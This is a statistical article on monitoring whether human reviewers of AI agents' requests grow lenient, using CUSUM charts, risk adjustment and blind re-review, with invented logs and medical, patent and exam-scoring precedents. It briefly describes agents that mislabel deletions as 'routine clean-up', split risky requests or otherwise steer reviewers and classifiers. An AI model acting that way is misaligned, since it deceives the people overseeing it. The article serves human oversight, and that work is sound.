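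A team may also want to know if reviewers have become stricter, since needless refusals may encourage people to bypass review. A two-sided CUSUM has a separate total for each direction. In the total for detecting a rise in the refusal rate from 8% to 10%, each refusal adds ln(0.10/0.08) = 0.223 and each approval subtracts 0.022. Cordier and colleagues use this design to look for either a doubling or a halving of a surgeon's complication rate. If each test gives a false alarm every 100 weeks, the two together give one about every 50 weeks.

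After an alarm, Cordier's and Hubig's teams both reset the total to zero and continue. If the hypothetical team's rate stays at 6%, the test tuned to 6% will signal again about every 1,600 decisions until the rate recovers or somebody changes the baseline.

### Bursts of similar requests and long shifts

All these figures assume independent decisions, but real requests often arrive in groups. A batch of 250 nearly identical harmless requests adds 250 × 0.0215 = 5.4 to the total, almost enough for an alarm by itself at *h* = 5.8. Similarly, if a reviewer who refuses only 5% of requests handles all 1,000 in one week, the total rises by about 6 on average, even though that reviewer is no more lenient than before.

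Mousavi and Reynolds measured how such correlation affects a CUSUM used in factory inspection and tuned to detect a rise in the defect rate from 1% to 2.5%. In their model, each item depends only on the one before it. A correlation of 0.10 between neighbours raises the chance of a defect right after another defect from 1% to 10.9%.

| Correlation between neighbouring items | Average items between false alarms |
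|---|---|
| 0 | 29,249 |
| 0.05 | 18,465 |
| 0.10 | 12,661 |
| 0.50 | 2,271 |

A conventional p-chart did no better. Its average interval between false alarms fell from 29,135 items to 11,200 at a correlation of 0.10. A CUSUM tuned to a larger rise, to 4%, was slightly more fragile, and its interval fell to 9,972. These figures are for a rise in a rare event, so they do not apply directly to a fall in refusals. A rough calculation for the invented log gives a similar result, in which a correlation of 0.10 would cut the average interval from 100,000 decisions to about 41,000.

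Besides counting each batch as one decision, the team can raise *h* until simulations that preserve the grouping give an acceptable false-alarm rate. The analyst can build these simulated logs by drawing whole days or shifts at random from the baseline quarter. Drawing single decisions would break up the groups and understate the false-alarm rate.

Mousavi and Reynolds prefer to build the correlation into the weights, because raising the limit alone does not give the fastest detection. Their test compares how likely each result is, given the one before it, at the baseline rate and at the lower rate. In the invented log with a correlation of 0.10, the chance of a refusal right after another refusal is 17.2% at the baseline rate and 15.4% at the lower one, so the second refusal gets a weight of ln(0.154/0.172) = −0.11. A refusal after an approval gets −0.29, a larger weight because it doesn't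 partly repeat the evidence from the previous result. An approval after another approval also gets a slightly smaller weight, 0.019 instead of 0.0215.

This model suits an agent that sends a few related requests in a row. It fits a reviewer's long work shift poorly, because the reviewer's habits affect hundreds of decisions, not just neighbouring ones. When several reviewers share a queue, neighbouring entries may also come from different people, which hides the correlation within each person's work.

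### Bristol and Shipman in hindsight

The best-known retrospective tests of this approach come from medicine. In *Risk-adjusted sequential probability ratio tests*, Spiegelhalter, Grigg and colleagues (2003) asked whether routine monitoring could have exposed two British medical scandals earlier. They examined deaths among babies under one year old who had heart surgery at Bristol Royal Infirmary between 1984 and 1995. They also examined deaths between 1979 and 1997 among patients aged 65 and over who were treated by Harold Shipman, a general practitioner who murdered more than 200 people. For comparison, they included a team of heart surgeons in London who operated on adults.

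They used the sequential probability ratio test, which is closely related to the CUSUM, and adjusted the expected number of deaths for patients' risk. The test adds the same kind of weights as the CUSUM but has a lower boundary instead of a reset at zero. When the total reaches that boundary, the analyst accepts that performance is normal.

With boundaries described in the paper as reasonable, the test could have raised an alarm at Bristol after the publication of the 1991 Cardiac Surgical Register, a national record of results. It gave no alarm for the London surgeons. For Shipman, it could have raised an alarm in 1985 or in 1997, a 12-year difference that depended on the data source and the comparison group.

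The Bristol figures looked less clear at the time. According to the Bristol Inquiry, the unit's annual report for 1987 gave a death rate of 26.5% for open-heart surgery on children under one, close to the national 21.8%. The next report gave 37.9% for children under one in 1988 and 27% for 1984–1987, when the national rate was 22%. Someone reading one report at a time could have attributed each figure to chance or unusually sick patients, at least until the 1988 figure. If someone had kept a running total, it would have included the excess from earlier years.

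Such results benefit from hindsight and overstate how well a live system would have performed. Spiegelhalter and colleagues knew which hospital and doctor to examine, and they could choose the comparison and the boundaries after the deaths had occurred. *Shipman's statistical legacy* (Spiegelhalter and Best, 2004) claims only that Shipman was "theoretically" detectable at the end of 1985, because nobody had data on the death rates of individual GPs' patients. The public inquiry later counted 64 victims up to that date, so even this ideal alarm would have come very late.

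A live system would also have had to watch more than 27,000 GPs. Researchers at Imperial College London tried CUSUM charts on 1,009 of them, using data from 1993 to 1999 and thresholds that allowed for testing so many people. Twelve GPs, including Shipman, crossed the threshold. The other 11 had many patients who died in care homes, which probably explained their high death rates.

An organisation that keeps a decision log already has the data the medical authorities lacked, but it could easily fool itself in the same way by testing a log after an incident. In a fairer trial, it would set the baseline, the target and *h* using only the first quarter, then replay the later decisions in order. It would also replay logs from teams with no known problem and count the alarms. Even then, an alarm would not establish the cause. Spiegelhalter and Best recommend using CUSUM alarms as a screening tool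 and following them with careful investigation, because many will reflect faulty data or a different mix of patients.

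## Telling looser standards from safer requests and different reviewers

When a chart signals, the rejection rate has probably fallen, but looser standards, safer requests or a change to more lenient reviewers could each have lowered it. Two figures for Claude Code show how hard these causes are to tell apart. In March 2026, Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users accept 93% of permission prompts. In August, Anthropic gave the figure as 97%. At face value, rejections fell from 7% of prompts to 3% in five months, a much steeper fall than the invented team's over two years.

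### Why 93% and 97% are hard to compare

Anthropic did not state which period or which users either figure covers, or how it calculated them. The method can make a large difference. Suppose one person sees 900 prompts and rejects 18, while ten others each see ten prompts and reject one. Together they reject 2.8% of the prompts, but the average of their individual rejection rates is 9.3%. If Anthropic averaged over people in March and over prompts in August, the figure could have changed without any change in behaviour.

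The people answering prompts probably changed too. Auto mode was new in March, and users who switched to it stopped seeing most prompts. The approval rate among the remaining users should have fallen if those who switched had been approving nearly everything, or risen if they were cautious people who trusted the classifier.

Allow-rules, which about half of active command-line users had written by June, could also raise or lower the figure, depending on whether the rules mostly removed routine prompts or prompts that users would have rejected.

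The agents also changed. Anthropic released new models between the two posts, and a better model may propose fewer commands that a user wants to refuse. Or users may have become less careful. Anthropic takes the 97% as a sign that many people approve by reflex, though it accepts that most prompts are probably for safe commands. To find out whether standards loosened between March and August, it would have to compare how the same users answered the same kinds of prompts in both months.

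### Two cases in which the overall rate misleads

Suppose the invented team sorts its 1,000 weekly requests into risky and routine. In the first quarter, 20% are risky. Reviewers refuse 30% of the risky requests and 2.5% of the routine ones, so they refuse 60 + 20 = 80 requests a week, or 8% of the total. The table shows two later situations.

| Invented log, per week | First quarter | Case 1: safer requests | Case 2: looser standard |
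|---|---|---|---|
| Risky requests | 200 | 100 | 300 |
| Rejection rate, risky | 30% | 30% | 20.8% |
| Rejection rate, routine | 2.5% | 2.5% | 2.5% |
| Overall rejection rate | 8% | 5.25% | 8% |
| Risky requests approved | 140 | 70 | about 238 |

In case 1, reviewers apply the same standard as before, but the overall rate falls below the p-chart's lower limit of 5.43% in about six weeks out of ten. The team would soon be investigating its reviewers, even though the rate fell because its agents had improved. In case 2, reviewers refuse a much smaller share of risky requests, but any chart of the overall rate would signal only by chance.

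With Case 1's invented class rates, the share of risky prompts at Anthropic would have to fall from about 16% to 2% for safer requests alone to explain the drop in rejections from 7% to 3%. That would be a large change for five months, but the true class rates may be quite different.

### Separate charts and reweighting

The simplest remedy is to chart each risk class separately. In case 1, both charts stay level. In case 2, the rate for risky requests falls from 30% to 20.8%. With 300 such requests a week, the lower limit is 22.1%, so an alarm is likely within a week or two.

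However, the case mix can change within a class. Suppose half of the risky requests are deletions, which reviewers refuse 50% of the time, and half are package installations, which they refuse 10% of the time. If installations grow to three quarters of the class, its rejection rate drops from 30% to 20%, almost the same fall as in case 2, although reviewers treat both kinds of request as before. Charting deletions and installations separately fixes this example, but after a few such splits each chart has too few requests to detect a change.

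A team that wants a single figure can reweight the classes to the baseline mix, a method epidemiologists call direct standardisation:

adjusted rate = sum over classes of (share of requests in the baseline × current rejection rate)

In case 1 this gives 0.2 × 30% + 0.8 × 2.5% = 8%, so the apparent loosening disappears. In case 2 it gives 0.2 × 20.8% + 0.8 × 2.5% = 6.2%, which reveals the hidden fall.

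Reweighting works badly when a class becomes rare, because a few decisions then carry a large weight. The adjusted weekly rate has a standard error of about 0.8 points with 200 risky requests, 1 point with 100 and 2.1 points with 20. A kind of request that did not exist in the baseline has no weight, so the team has to track it separately. The separate charts are worth keeping because opposite changes can cancel out in the adjusted rate. If reviewers in case 2 had also begun to refuse 4.8% of routine requests, the adjusted rate would be back at 8%.

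### The risk-adjusted CUSUM

When there are many kinds of request, it is easier to estimate each request's probability of rejection than to sort requests into classes. In 2000, Steiner and colleagues applied this principle in a CUSUM for monitoring surgeons. They estimated each patient's risk of death from age and illnesses, and gave a death more weight if the patient had been likely to survive.

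The test looks for a change in the odds, meaning the probability of an event divided by the probability that it does not happen. For a decision log, let *p* be the chance that first-quarter reviewers would have refused the request, and let *R* be the factor by which loosening multiplies the odds of refusal. The weights are:

- approval: *W* = −ln(1 − *p* + *Rp*)
- refusal: *W* = ln *R* − ln(1 − *p* + *Rp*)

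A fall from 8% to 6% corresponds to *R* = 0.734. If every request has a *p* of 8%, these formulas give the same weights as the ordinary CUSUM. If requests differ, the weights differ too:

| Expected chance of refusal (invented log) | An approval adds | A refusal subtracts |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5% | 0.007 | 0.303 |
| 8% | 0.022 | 0.288 |
| 30% | 0.083 | 0.226 |
| 80% | 0.239 | 0.070 |

Approving a request that the first-quarter team refused four times out of five adds as much evidence of loosening as 36 routine approvals.

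In case 1, the ordinary CUSUM rises by about 5.3 a week, so with an alarm height of 5.8 it gives a false alarm in little more than a week. The risk-adjusted CUSUM tends downward and stays near zero. In case 2, the ordinary CUSUM tends downward, while the risk-adjusted one rises by about 4.9 a week and soon signals. It signals even though its formula assumes that loosening affects the odds for all requests equally, and here the loosening affected only the risky ones.

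The expected probabilities usually come from logistic regression, which fits the log of the odds to features of each case. Wittenberg (2022), in *Modeling the patient mix for risk-adjusted CUSUM charts*, fitted such a model to 2,218 heart operations at a British hospital, with a risk score from 0 to 71 as the only feature. The model gives an expected death rate of about 2.5% at a score of 0 and 20% at a score of 30. A team could fit the same kind of model to its first-quarter decisions, using features such as the type of action, whether anyone can undo it and which systems it touches.

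In *Debate*, Steiner and Woodall (2016) compared the risk-adjusted CUSUM with the variable life-adjusted display, a popular chart that adds up expected minus actual deaths and never resets. They simulated 10,000 CUSUM charts for each of four situations and took the display's results from an earlier study of the same situations. When six patients in a row died after a long ordinary period, every CUSUM was above its limit at the 100th patient, but only 32% of the displays were outside theirs. When the death rate was 2% from the start instead of the expected 1%, 8% of the displays and 1% of the CUSUMs were past their limits after 25 patients, but after 200 patients the shares were 21% and 32%. When the rate rose from 10% to 12.5%, only 12% of the CUSUMs and 7% of the displays were past their limits a hundred patients later.

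All the simulated patients in each comparison had the same expected risk, so these results support the reset at zero but provide little evidence about risk adjustment itself. Steiner and Woodall still suggest showing surgeons the display because it is easy to read, and running a CUSUM in the background to raise alarms. The same arrangement would suit a review team, because a manager can understand "35 fewer refusals than expected" more easily than a CUSUM total of 5.8.

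### Why risk adjustment does not remove the case mix entirely

Even with a correct risk model, the false-alarm rate depends on the mix of requests. In the invented log, a decision on a request with a 30% expected chance of refusal moves the total about nine times as far on average as a decision on one with a 2.5% chance, although a single refusal moves it less for the riskier request. A riskier mix therefore leads to faster detection but also more frequent false alarms.

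Wittenberg measured how much the mix of patients changes the interval between false alarms. He set a chart to give a false alarm every 7,500 patients on average with the hospital's original mix, then recalculated the interval for more than 100,000 other mixes. The interval was about 6,100 patients for the surgeon with the riskiest patients and about 10,800 for the surgeon with the safest. Two artificial extremes gave about 4,300 and 12,400. The average risk score mattered far more than the shape of the distribution. The hospital's actual mix changed little from year to year, and using a single year's mix changed the interval by at most about a tenth.

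The invented team's chart would average about 117 weeks between false alarms with the original mix of requests, using the earlier approximation for the ordinary CUSUM. The average would rise to about 169 weeks if risky requests fell to 10% of the total, and drop to about 89 weeks if they rose to 30%. These changes are small compared with the effect of leaving the chart unadjusted, which produces a false alarm almost immediately in case 1.

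Wittenberg also shows simulated charts that go wrong. In one, patients become riskier after the 200th operation, the surgeon's performance stays the same, and the chart signals deterioration at patient 349. In another, the odds of death double just as patients become safer, and the chart gives no alarm. Each is a single sequence and shouldn't be taken as typical. With an average of 4,300 patients between false alarms, a false alarm would come within 150 patients only about 3% of the time. The missed change fits a general pattern in which detection is slower when patients are safer. Even with limits reset for each mix, detecting a doubling of the odds took an average of 296 patients in the safest mix and 142 in the riskiest. Similarly, as agents' requests become safer, each decision reveals less about the reviewers' standard.

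Wittenberg recommends either monitoring the mix alongside performance or using "dynamic" limits. To set dynamic limits, the analyst takes the requests as they arrived, repeatedly simulates decisions on them at the baseline probabilities, and adjusts the alarm height to keep the chance of a false alarm constant. A chart of the average expected probability is easier to maintain and would show the team when its false-alarm rate had probably changed.

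### When the risk score drifts as well

All these adjustments need a risk score that does not depend on the reviewers' current opinion. Suppose the invented team's reviewers assign the classes themselves. They come to regard 50 of each week's 200 risky requests as routine and approve all 50, where they would once have refused 15. They now refuse 45 of the 150 requests still labelled risky (30%, as before) and 20 of the 850 labelled routine (2.4%). A risk model using these labels would predict about 66 refusals, close to the 65 the team makes.

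The adjusted charts therefore stay flat, and an analyst would conclude that the agents' requests had become safer. Adjustment does harm here because the drop in the overall rate from 8% to 6.5% would have led someone to investigate.

Refitting the risk model on recent decisions hides loosening, just as a rolling baseline does. If reviewers start approving most deletions, a model updated every quarter will soon predict those approvals, and each one will look normal. So the team should keep both the model and the baseline fixed.

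The score should not rely on the agent's description of its request either. An agent that calls a deletion "routine clean-up" could lower its expected chance of refusal, and the approval would then be weaker evidence of loosening. Anthropic's classifier for auto mode sees the user's messages and the agent's commands, but Anthropic removes the agent's explanations so that the agent cannot talk the classifier into a bad decision. A risk score for monitoring can use the same inputs.

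### Changed reviewers or changed minds

If the log identifies reviewers, an analyst can work out how much of a fall in the refusal rate comes from changed standards and how much from a change in who reviews requests. Suppose strict reviewers refuse 10% of requests at first and 9% later, while lenient reviewers go from 5% to 4.5%. Over the same period, the strict reviewers' share of decisions falls from 60% to a third. Together, these changes lower the team's refusal rate from 8% to 6%.

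- **Change of reviewers:** the strict group's share fell by 26.7 points, and the average gap between the groups was 4.75 points, which accounts for 1.27 points of the fall.
- **Change within reviewers:** the strict group fell by 1 point and the lenient group by 0.5. Weighted by their average shares, this accounts for the other 0.73 points.

This calculation assumes that both groups see similar requests. If the team sends its hardest cases to senior reviewers, they will refuse more even if their standard is the same as everyone else's. Random assignment solves this by making reviewers' requests alike on average, including in ways nobody recorded. Even then, if two reviewers with the same standard each make 1,300 decisions in a quarter, their refusal rates will typically differ by about a percentage point by chance.

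Random assignment cannot show why everybody's rate fell at once. Safer requests would reach all reviewers equally, and so would a general loosening of the team's culture. For that question the analyst still needs the risk score, and she can combine the two in one model:

log odds of refusal = reviewer effect + quarter effect + effect of the request's risk

The reviewer effect accounts for how strict each reviewer consistently is, so a change in who is on the rota no longer shifts the quarter effect. The quarter effect then measures the average change in individual reviewers' decisions, after adjusting for recorded risk.

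Such a model depends on reviewers who stay from one period to the next. If three of the invented team's ten reviewers work in both the first and ninth quarters, a two-point fall in their combined rate is about 3.5 times its standard error. If only one stays, the same fall is about twice its standard error, and the result reflects only that person's decisions. A reviewer who worked alongside both the old team and the new one also helps, because their decisions can be compared with those of both teams. If everyone leaves at once, no model can separate the new team's standard from the new quarter's requests.

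Because a reviewer's experience equals the current date minus their starting date, the data look exactly the same whether every reviewer becomes slightly more lenient with each quarter of experience or the whole team loosens with each calendar quarter. Rotating reviewers out might help in the first case but would do little in the second. Analysts often separate the two by grouping experience into blocks, such as two years, but this assumes that experience makes no difference within a block.

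### What patent examiners' decisions show

The best evidence from a large approval log comes from the US Patent and Trademark Office. Examiners there must grant a patent unless they can give a reason to refuse it, so an examiner who runs out of time has to approve. In *Is the Time Allocated to Review Patent Applications Inducing Examiners to Grant Invalid Patents?*, Frakes and Wasserman (2014) studied whether shorter reviews lead to more grants, using 1.4 million applications filed from 2001 onwards and decided by roughly 9,000 examiners. Supervisors generally assign applications at random within a technical group.

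Promotion reduces a patent examiner's time per application. In artificial intelligence, for example, it falls from 45.1 hours at pay grade 7 to 23.4 at grade 14. Frakes and Wasserman followed the same examiners through promotions and found that their grant rate was 19 percentage points higher at grade 14 than at grade 7, or 10.8 points higher after allowing for years of experience. In the higher grades, where examiners stay long enough to follow over time, the rate jumped on promotion. At grade 14 it then fell by about 2 points by the fifth or sixth year, which does not look like steady loosening over time.

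Lemley and Sampat found that more experienced patent examiners granted more patents. Frakes and Wasserman later found the same steady rise when they did not control for differences between examiners. When they did, an examiner's grant rate rose by about 8 percentage points in the first few years, levelled off, and returned to its starting level after 14 years. The steady rise probably came in part from who stayed, since examiners who remain for decades may have been more lenient from the beginning. An analyst who compared veteran reviewers of agent requests with newcomers could likewise mistake a difference between reviewers for a loosening of standards.

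The link to review time is fairly convincing. Examiners with less time searched less for earlier inventions and made fewer of the most laborious kind of rejection. The last two promotions also reduce supervision, which could explain some of the rise in grant rates, but rates had already risen at earlier promotions that changed only review time. The claim that the extra patents were invalid is weaker, because it assumes that examiners decide correctly when they have enough time.

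In a second study, *Patent Office Cohorts* (2016), Frakes and Wasserman found that examiners' habits also depend on when they joined. Average grant rates by year of hiring ranged from about 84% to 45%. Much of that gap reflected differences in experience, period and technology, but after adjusting for these, examiners hired in 1993 still had a grant rate about 11 percentage points higher than those hired in the late 2000s. Frakes and Wasserman connect this to the office's culture, which became more restrictive around 2003. Everyone's grant rate fell somewhat, but new examiners started at a lower rate than their colleagues and remained below them.

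This fits the idea that newcomers learn their standard from the practice they find when they arrive, though here the newcomers were stricter. It also means hiring can move a team's rejection rate for years after the policy has changed. The sizes of these effects probably don't transfer to agent oversight, since a patent examiner spends an average of 19 hours on an application and a reviewer of agent requests may spend seconds. Examiners were promoted at different times, which let Frakes and Wasserman separate the effect of having less time from changes that affected the whole office. An oversight team could use the same design by introducing a new quota or screen to a few reviewers at a time.

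### When decisions change the requests that follow

Reviewers' decisions can also change the case mix. An agent that remembers being refused may stop proposing deletions or split one large deletion into several small ones, and an agent whose risky requests are approved may make more of them.

Case 2 may be an example. Reviewers approved about 98 more risky requests a week than in the first quarter. At the old rejection rate, they would still have approved 70 more because there were more requests. The other 28 come from the lower rejection rate. But if the earlier leniency encouraged the agents to ask, all 98 result from loosening, and adjusting for case mix hides most of them. The adjusted chart shows whether reviewers treat a given request differently. The team also needs to count the approved risky requests to see how much risk the organisation is now accepting.

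Hospitals have a related problem with software that predicts which patients will fall ill. When the software predicts a high risk, doctors treat the patient, the illness often never appears, and the prediction looks wrong. This effect, in which a prediction alters the outcome it predicts, is called "performativity". Feng, Gossmann and colleagues (2024), in *Monitoring machine learning-based risk prediction algorithms in the presence of performativity*, considered a simple solution, checking the software only on untreated patients. But these patients mostly have a low predicted risk, and the group changes as doctors come to trust the software more or less.

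Feng and colleagues therefore advise against monitoring overall measures such as the error rate. They monitor how often the illness occurs *at each level of predicted risk*, which does not depend on how many patients there are at each level. They prove that looking only at untreated patients is then valid under either of two conditions:

- Among patients with the same predicted risk and other recorded features, the doctor's choice of treatment is unrelated to how the patient would have fared without it.
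- Doctors do act on something unrecorded, but the resulting bias at each level of risk stays constant over time, so it cancels out when the analyst looks for a change.

A decision log has the same kind of gap when an automated checker passes only the doubtful requests on to people. Comparing the human reviewers' rejection rates at each level of risk is reasonable while the checker stays the same, because any bias in its selection should stay roughly constant. That assumption no longer holds when the checker is updated, so the team should treat each new version as a break in the chart. This argument extends the reasoning of Feng and colleagues, whose proofs cover patients' outcomes and not reviewers' decisions.

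Their simulations also show how a filter can hide a problem. The software's predictions went wrong mainly for high-risk patients, and the more doctors trusted it, the fewer of those patients went untreated. Alarms generally came later as trust grew. One alternative method, which gives extra weight to the rare untreated patients, never raised an alarm at the highest level of trust, even though the simulation supplied it with the true treatment probabilities. In an approval log, agents or filters could similarly remove the requests that would reveal looser standards.

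These models also can't adjust for a feature that nobody recorded. If deletions became safer because engineers had started making backups, and the log doesn't mention backups, reviewers who sensibly approve more deletions will appear to have loosened their standards. The surest way to rule this out is to have reviewers judge an identical request twice.

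## Re-reviewing a sample of past decisions

In a re-review, reviewers give a sample of old requests a second, blind judgement, and an analyst compares it with the original decision. Both judgements cover the same requests, so the case mix is identical, even in features that nobody recorded, and safer requests cannot explain a difference between the judgements.

Re-reviewing the same requests holds constant *d*, the share of dangerous requests in the earlier formula for the rejection rate. If the rejection rate on the sample changes, reviewers must be treating dangerous requests, harmless requests, or both differently. Determining which requires cases with known answers.

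A sample from the first quarter covers only the kinds of requests that agents made then. If agents began making payments a year later, the team needs a second sample from the first months of that work to learn what standards reviewers first applied to payments.

### Trend scoring in exams

Exam boards face the same problem with questions that students answer in their own words. If average marks rise from one year to the next, either the students have improved or the markers have become more generous. In trend scoring, today's markers rescore a sample of answers from an earlier year, and analysts compare the two sets of marks.

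The National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP), which tests samples of American pupils, routinely re-marks answers from past assessments. NCES, the federal statistics agency responsible for it, describes a computer system that presents previously marked answers from an earlier assessment to current scorers. NCES's *Score Range and Percentage of Exact Agreement for the Constructed-Response Items* covers reading answers that nine-year-olds gave in 2012 and that scorers marked again eight years later, in 2020.

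NAEP also measures how much scorers disagree within a single year. A second scorer marks a random 5% of answers in large assessments (about 1,000 of 20,000) and 25% in small ones (about 500 of 2,000). According to NCES's *Mathematics Interrater Agreement*, supervisors can view the results for the whole team, or for one scorer against the rest, in a grid with first scores in rows and second scores in columns.

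These same-year figures show how much disagreement to expect without drift. NCES advises that agreement between years should be close to the agreement among scorers in the earlier year. Agreement should be nearly 100% on a simple two-point mathematics question, but 60% is acceptable on a complex writing task with a six-point scale.

The invented team could have a second reviewer judge 5% of its first-quarter requests, or 650 requests, but only about 52 of those would be refusals, so it would do better to double-review a larger share of the refusals. Supervisors' spot checks can't replace a second review. NAEP supervisors check about 5% of each scorer's work with the scores visible, which helps them correct mistakes, but a supervisor who sees a plausible score may just accept it.

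Reviewers of agent requests will probably disagree more often than exam markers do. NAEP scorers train on one question at a time with a detailed scoring guide, while agent reviewers may have only a vague policy to apply to many kinds of request.

### Preparing and running a re-review

The team should draw separate samples of refusals and approvals within each risk class. A simple random sample of 400 requests from the invented log would contain only about 32 refusals. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* gives a similar example for testing automated graders. If 2% of items are defective, a sample of 100 with the same proportion contains two defects, and missing one lowers the measured detection rate by 50 percentage points. With 40 defects in the sample, one miss lowers it by 2.5 points.

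Reviewers need the information the original reviewer had, including the request as it appeared on the screen, the user's instructions and the policy in force at the time. They should not see anything that came later. If engineers have since started making backups, a reviewer should still judge an earlier deletion as one made without a backup.

Hiding the original decision also means removing indirect clues to it. For example, a reviewer who sees that the package in question is now installed can infer that the original reviewer probably approved it. Incident reports also have to be removed, because they reveal the outcome.

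The team should mix the old requests randomly among current ones. Reviewers who know they are being audited may read more carefully than usual, and the team would learn only how they behave in audits. Spreading 400 old requests over a quarter adds about 31 a week to the invented team's 1,000. The system must not run the command when a reviewer approves an old request, and it should replace dates and version numbers that would show that the request is old. Telling reviewers that some requests are old is fairer than keeping the practice secret, and it does not reveal which ones.

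Several reviewers should judge each old request, because a single judgement depends heavily on who made it. With three reviewers per request, the invented team would have about 9% more work for a quarter. The analyst should average the individual judgements rather than take a majority vote. If each reviewer has a 30% chance of refusing a borderline request, a majority of three will refuse it only about 22% of the time. Comparing majority votes with the original decisions, each made by one person, could therefore suggest loosening where there is none.

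### A sample that wrongly suggests loosening

Suppose the invented team re-reviews 200 refusals and 200 approvals from the first quarter, and its standards have not changed. Reviewers again refuse 70% of the old refusals, and they now refuse 2.6% of the old approvals. About 60 decisions change from refusal to approval, and about five change from approval to refusal. A manager who saw those two counts would wrongly conclude that the team had become far more lenient.

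But refusals make up half of the sample and only 8% of the log. The quarter had 1,040 refusals and 11,960 approvals, so each sampled refusal stands for 5.2 decisions and each sampled approval for 59.8. Scaled up, about 312 refusals would become approvals and about 311 approvals would become refusals. Both figures are 2.4% of the log, and the rejection rate stays at 8%:

rejection rate on re-review = 0.08 × 70% + 0.92 × 2.6% = 8%

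Refusals flip more often than approvals on re-review because reviewers disagree about borderline requests. Some of the refused requests happened to reach a strict reviewer the first time, and most of these reach a more typical reviewer the second time. This is regression to the mean. The same thing happens to borderline requests that a lenient reviewer approved, but they make up a smaller share of approvals, which outnumber refusals by more than eleven to one.

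The table compares this case with two real changes, the team becoming more lenient and its reviewers becoming less consistent, perhaps because they read less carefully.

| Invented log | No drift | Looser standard | Less consistent reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old refusals refused again | 70% | 50% | 40% |
| Old approvals now refused | 2.6% | 1.1% | 5.2% |
| Flips to approval, out of 200 refusals | 60 | 100 | 120 |
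| Flips to refusal, out of 200 approvals | 5 | 2 | 10 |
| Flips to approval, share of log | 2.4% | 4% | 4.8% |
| Flips to refusal, share of log | 2.4% | 1% | 4.8% |
| Rejection rate on re-review | 8% | 5% | 8% |
| Agreement with original decisions, share of log | 95.2% | 95.0% | 90.4% |

When reviewers apply a looser standard, flips to approval outnumber flips to refusal by four to one after weighting, and the rejection rate falls to about 5%. Agreement with the original decisions hardly changes, because approvals make up most of the log and reviewers confirm slightly more of them. A team that followed NAEP's rule of comparing agreement rates would miss the loosening, so it should also count flips in each direction.

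In the last column, reviewers now approve most of the requests they once refused. Any chart of the rejection rate would still look normal, because they refuse the same number of requests overall by rejecting different ones.

The sample needs both approvals and refusals, even though only approved requests can do harm. An old approval can change only to a refusal, so re-reviewing approvals alone always makes reviewers seem to have become stricter. They now refuse 2.6% of the old approvals if their standard hasn't changed, and 1.1% if it is much looser. Re-reviewing refusals alone always makes reviewers seem to have become more lenient.

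Even a correctly weighted estimate from 400 requests is rough. Each approval reversed on re-review moves the estimated rejection rate by 0.46 points, while each reversed refusal moves it by 0.04. With no drift, the standard error is about 1.07 points, so a true rate of 8% could easily come out as 6% or 10%. Sampling 80 refusals and 320 approvals reduces the standard error to 0.92 points. To detect a two-point fall reliably, the invented team would need about 150 refusals and 600 approvals, which would make the fall equal to three standard errors.

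### How the sampling plan distorts standard tests

Exam researchers at ETS, a large American testing organisation, found the same problem in trend scoring. Programmes usually decide in advance how many old answers to draw at each original score. In *Investigating Constructed-Response Scoring Over Time*, Donoghue, McClellan and Hess (2022) calculated that this choice can distort both the agreement rate and the *t*-statistic (the difference between two average scores divided by its standard error).

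*Using Ordinal Rescore Measures to Monitor Rater Drift* (Donoghue and Sgammato, 2025) gives an extreme example in which second scorers rescore samples of 100 old answers, each originally scored 1 or 2. In every sample, they give each score half the time, whatever the original score. If the sample has 50 answers at each original score, the original and second scores have the same average. If 90 of the answers originally scored 2, the second scorers appear much harsher, with a *t* of 6.83. If 80 originally scored 1, they appear much more lenient, with a *t* of −4.66.

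Cohen's kappa, which corrects agreement for chance, has the same weakness. McClellan, Donoghue and Gladkova (2023), in *Properties of Three Statistics Used to Monitor the Quality of Constructed-Response Scoring*, worked through yes-or-no scores where nothing had changed between the two occasions:

| Share of sample with an original score of 1 | Agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| 80%, as in the original scoring | 84% | 0.50 |
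| 90% | 87% | 0.41 |
| 70% | 81% | 0.525 |

Here agreement rises while kappa falls. McClellan and colleagues warn that such a fall could lead a programme to retrain its scorers for no reason.

They also found one statistic that the sampling plan does not affect, the odds ratio. In a re-review, this is the odds that reviewers refuse a request that was originally refused, divided by the odds that they refuse one that was originally approved. But the odds ratio measures how closely the old and new decisions are associated, and a general loosening can leave that association almost unchanged. In the invented log, the odds ratio is about 87 with no drift and about 90 with the looser standard.

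A badly chosen sample can also hide a real change. McClellan and colleagues recount that the 2022 calculations produced samples with practically no power to detect a change. If the invented team had loosened its standard and re-reviewed 391 approvals and nine refusals, it would see about four flips in each direction and might conclude that its standard had not changed.

Weighting the sample to match the log corrects the estimate, but Donoghue and colleagues caution that the usual formulas for statistical significance may still be wrong. The invented team above avoids this problem by treating refusals and approvals as two separate samples when it calculates standard errors.

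Donoghue and Sgammato recommend a test that works with any sampling plan. Among answers that first received a given score, the analyst compares the second scores given in the earlier year with those given by today's scorers, then combines the results for all the first scores. They simulated 78,750 combinations of conditions, 1,000 times each, with samples of 50 to 1,000 answers. The conventional paired test gave far too many false alarms when the sample had equal numbers of answers at each score. The versions of their test that used averages gave false alarms about 2% of the time, below the intended 5%, and detected on average 77% to 79% of real changes.

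For the invented team, this means comparing re-reviews with double reviews from the first quarter. Suppose it has 200 refusals and 200 approvals of each kind. Back then, second reviewers confirmed 70% of refusals, and now they confirm 50%, a difference of 4.2 standard errors. For approvals, the fall from 2.6% to 1.1% is only 1.1 standard errors. The two results combine as:

*z* = Σ *w* × (earlier rate − later rate) / √(Σ *w*² × SE²)

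where SE is the standard error of each difference and *w* is its weight. If both groups count equally, *z* is 4.3. If each group counts in proportion to its share of the log, *z* is 2.3, because the few flips among approvals then dominate. Donoghue and Sgammato found the second kind of weighting slightly better on average, but their simulated yes-or-no scores were less lopsided than a log with 8% refusals. It makes sense to use equal weights to test whether the standard has changed, and the log's own proportions to estimate how far the rejection rate has moved.

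Without double reviews from the first quarter, the team cannot know whether confirming 50% of refusals is unusual. It can still check whether the weighted flips balance. This should reveal a change in the overall rate, but it would not detect inconsistent reviewers.

### Who should judge the old requests

| Who judges | What the analyst compares | What the difference isolates |
|---|---|---|
| The current team | Its judgements of old requests with the original decisions | Any change in the team's standard, through changed minds or changed staff |
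| Original reviewers | Their new judgements with their own old decisions | Changed minds among those people |
| A fixed panel | Its judgements of old requests with its judgements of recent ones | A change in the requests |

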